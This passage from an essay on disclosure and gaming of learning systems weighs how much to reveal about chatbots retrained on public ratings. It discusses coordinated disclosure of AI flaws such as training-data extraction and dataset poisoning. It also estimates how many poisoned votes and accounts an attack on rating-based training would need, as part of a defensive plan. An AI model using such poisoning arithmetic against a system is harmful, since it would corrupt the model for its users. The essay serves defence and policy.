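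A bigger problem is that regulators may not act on what they see. Talbert replies that publishing the criteria would only shift enforcement to people who aren't accountable for the results. He would rather strengthen the regulators by letting independent auditors inspect private models and by requiring reports on how a system's performance differs between groups. He would also give individuals better legal ways to challenge decisions.

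This is a sensible plan for governments that will pay for it, but it may take years. The European Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and issued a first fine, of €120 million, two years later, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Readers of Twitter's published code found the mass-blocking flaw in three days, but they could not make the company fix it. A regulator might have been able to, so it would be a mistake to rely on only public readers or only regulators.

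### Who has to prove the risk

Cofone and Strandburg want anyone who claims that disclosure would cause gaming to show how, feature by feature. They point out that operators have their own reasons for secrecy, such as hiding bias or avoiding the expense of better decisions. For example, a software company might choose job applicants by the computer magazines they subscribe to. It would be right to fear gaming, because anyone can take out a subscription, but it should never have used such a weak measure. If the law made it disclose its criteria, it might switch to grades in programming courses. These are much harder to fake, and applicants who tried to raise them would probably become better programmers.

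An operator can be right that disclosure would ruin its system and still have a bad argument for secrecy. An auditor could check how well the secret measure predicts what the operator cares about, and whether a measure that holds up better under disclosure would predict it about as well. If so, the operator should get time to replace the secret measure rather than permission to hide it indefinitely.

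Disclosing a measure that nobody can game may still expose a bad rule. Cofone and Strandburg point out that if an employer prefers tall people for stocking shelves, a short applicant who learns this can argue that short people are better at filling the lower shelves.

An operator asked for this proof might have to reveal the weakness to show that it exists, but it could give the evidence to a regulator or court in confidence. In the dispute over Google's spam scores, for example, Google could have submitted measurements under seal to support its affidavit. An operator with no past disclosure to measure could run small paid trials like those in Kenya, or let testers attack a copy of the system with and without the documentation. If a company has done neither, a regulator can't tell whether it is right about the danger.

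For systems that learn from the public, there is a case for shifting the burden of proof from operators to outsiders as the information becomes more specific. It seems reasonable to expect an operator to justify hiding the fact that its system learns or the signals it uses, and to expect outsiders to justify a demand for current detection thresholds. Nobody needs to prove that a working method for poisoning a chatbot would help attackers.

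### Disclosure as a way to contest decisions

Some people need information because nobody else will act for them. Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's secret formula and used low ratings as a reason to dismiss them. The teachers couldn't check the calculations, and an oversight body run by the same district might never have objected. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers proceed with their claim that this denied them a fair procedure, and the district then agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

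Talbert accepts that people find it harder to challenge a decision without details of the system, but says they need to know only that an algorithm was involved, what general kinds of information it used, and how to appeal. This would not have been enough for the teachers in Houston, who already knew that the scores came from their pupils' test results and needed the calculations. But the calculations didn't have to be public, since an expert working for the teachers could have checked the formula under a confidentiality order.

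The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in February 2025. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check, and the court ruled that the credit-checking company had to explain which of her data it had used and how, in terms she could understand, not just give her a complex formula. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

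This procedure suits decisions about a particular person better than it suits chatbots. For example, someone might plant ratings that teach a chatbot to say a restaurant is dirty. The restaurant's owner may never have used the chatbot, and it has made no decision about her in the usual sense. Publishing the weights would not help her much either. She needs somewhere to report the false statement and an operator required to investigate whether the training data caused it. A public description of the signals would help her lawyer know what to ask for.

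### Reporting a flaw before publishing it

Researchers who find a flaw in software often use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix it before telling the public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so users have time to install the patch. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

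AI researchers have also adopted the 90-day wait between reporting a flaw and publishing it. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT would sometimes reveal pieces of its training data, including people's contact details, when asked to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November. OpenAI could block that request, but the memorised text would remain in the model. The researchers warned that blocking one attack doesn't fix the weakness behind it, and the same is true of most flaws in learning systems.

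It can also be harder to decide whom to tell, because a poisoned dataset may affect its maintainers, every developer who trained on it and every company that built a product on one of those models, whereas an app usually has one maker. The maintainers should hear first, since they can stop further damage, and then the developers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. It also calls for legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, because companies' terms of use often forbid such testing.

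A centre like this could also help when an operator denies a flaw, as Twitter did with mass blocking. Independent experts could at least have examined the company's logs and reported whether organised groups were hurting their targets.

The deadline for publishing details of a flaw should depend on how long the operator needs to fix it. The operator can stop using a signal or go back to an earlier model within days, but may need several weeks to remove bad data and retrain. Ninety days is a reasonable upper limit for both, since an operator that knows the details will be published regardless has a reason to start work. When attackers are already using the flaw and users can protect themselves, the operator should warn users almost immediately, as Microsoft did when it told people how to inspect what their AI assistants had saved.

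If no patch exists when the deadline arrives, waiting longer will not produce one unless somebody is working on it. Researchers should then publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the systems it affects, and any partial defences. They can share working code, exact prompts and trigger phrases only with vetted researchers who are looking for a fix. Souly and colleagues did something close to this when they published their 250-document finding without releasing code or data.

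Skilled attackers may be able to work out the missing details, but most of those who joined the attack on Tay only copied an instruction that someone else had posted. Withholding the exact instructions therefore hinders such people most. Researchers should also reconsider what they are withholding at set intervals, perhaps every six months. Otherwise the lack of a patch could become a permanent excuse for hiding a flaw that the operator finds too expensive to fix.

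### A plan for a chatbot that learns from ratings

Suppose a company retrains its chatbot every month on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and 500,000 accounts rate at least one answer in a typical month. The company wants to explain as much as it safely can. It could divide the information as follows.

| Level | Users | Auditors | Nobody outside the company | Defence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
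| It learns from the public | A notice beside the rating buttons, with an opt-out | The share of training data that comes from ratings | Nothing | Tests before each release, and a saved earlier version |
| Signals | Thumbs up, thumbs down, and any reason the user selects | The same, plus signals on trial | Nothing | At most one counted rating per account each month |
| Weights and timing | Monthly updates, the rough importance of ratings, and release notes | Exact weights, sampling rate and training method | Which accounts the next sample will include | Random sampling, and paid reviewers whose judgments count for more |
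| Detection | That the company ignores suspicious ratings, and how to appeal a suspension | The detector, its error rates and last month's thresholds | This month's thresholds | Limits that still work if the detector fails |
| Known weaknesses | Fixed flaws, and open ones that users can guard against | Every open flaw, with a deadline for fixing it | Working instructions for attacking an open flaw | A fix, or a partial defence and a publication date |

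The notice beside the buttons gives attackers almost no help, but the company should not post it until it can test a new version of the system and withdraw that version if necessary. The tests must check for flattery as well as planted falsehoods. The notice would also cover part of what AB 2013 and the EU's training summary require, though the company would still have to file both disclosures.

The limit on ratings does more to stop an attack than hiding the signals would. Suppose the company randomly selects 1% of accounts each month and uses one rating from each, which gives it about 5,000 ratings. An attacker who casts 10,000 votes from one account has a 99% chance of getting none of them into the training data, and can get in one at most. About 100 poisoned votes were enough to mislead Hillel and colleagues' small model, and getting that many in would take about 10,000 accounts. If each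 account costs $2 to set up and must be three months old before its ratings count, the attack costs about $20,000 and takes at least three months.

Keeping the sampling rate from the public has a small benefit. If the company uses 1% of accounts and an attacker guesses 10%, he will buy 1,000 accounts for $2,000, get about ten ratings into the training data, and probably see no effect. Publishing the rate would prevent that mistake, but he would also learn that a serious attempt costs ten times as much, which might deter him. Auditors need the exact rate to check the company's claims.

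The sample could still be weak on narrow subjects. If only five of the 5,000 ratings concern a small brand of shampoo, an attacker with 2,000 accounts could add about 20 more and outnumber them. The company should have paid reviewers judge such answers, or wait to train on ratings about a subject until it has enough from long-standing accounts. It should do this before it explains how much ratings count, because the explanation could attract companies that want to promote a product.

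The company draws a new random selection of accounts every month, so auditors can see the old selection after each release without helping anyone predict the next. They can also safely see the detector's old thresholds, provided the company changes them substantially each month. If this month's thresholds are nearly the same as last month's, a leak from the auditors would still help an attacker.

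The company can discard a suspicious rating without telling the user, who loses very little. If it suspends an account, it should tell the owner the general reason and have a person review any appeal, because the owner may depend on the service. Auditors should check whether the detector wrongly discards more ratings from some groups, such as people who write in a second language, since those users would have less influence on the chatbot without knowing it.

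For a flaw that hasn't been fixed, auditors could watch the company run the attack on a test copy of the chatbot, so they wouldn't need to take the instructions away. Monthly retraining also provides a natural deadline. If bad ratings caused the flaw, the company can remove them before the next run and publish an account of the flaw once the new version passes its tests. If two or three runs go by without a fix, it should stop training on the affected ratings and tell users it has done so.
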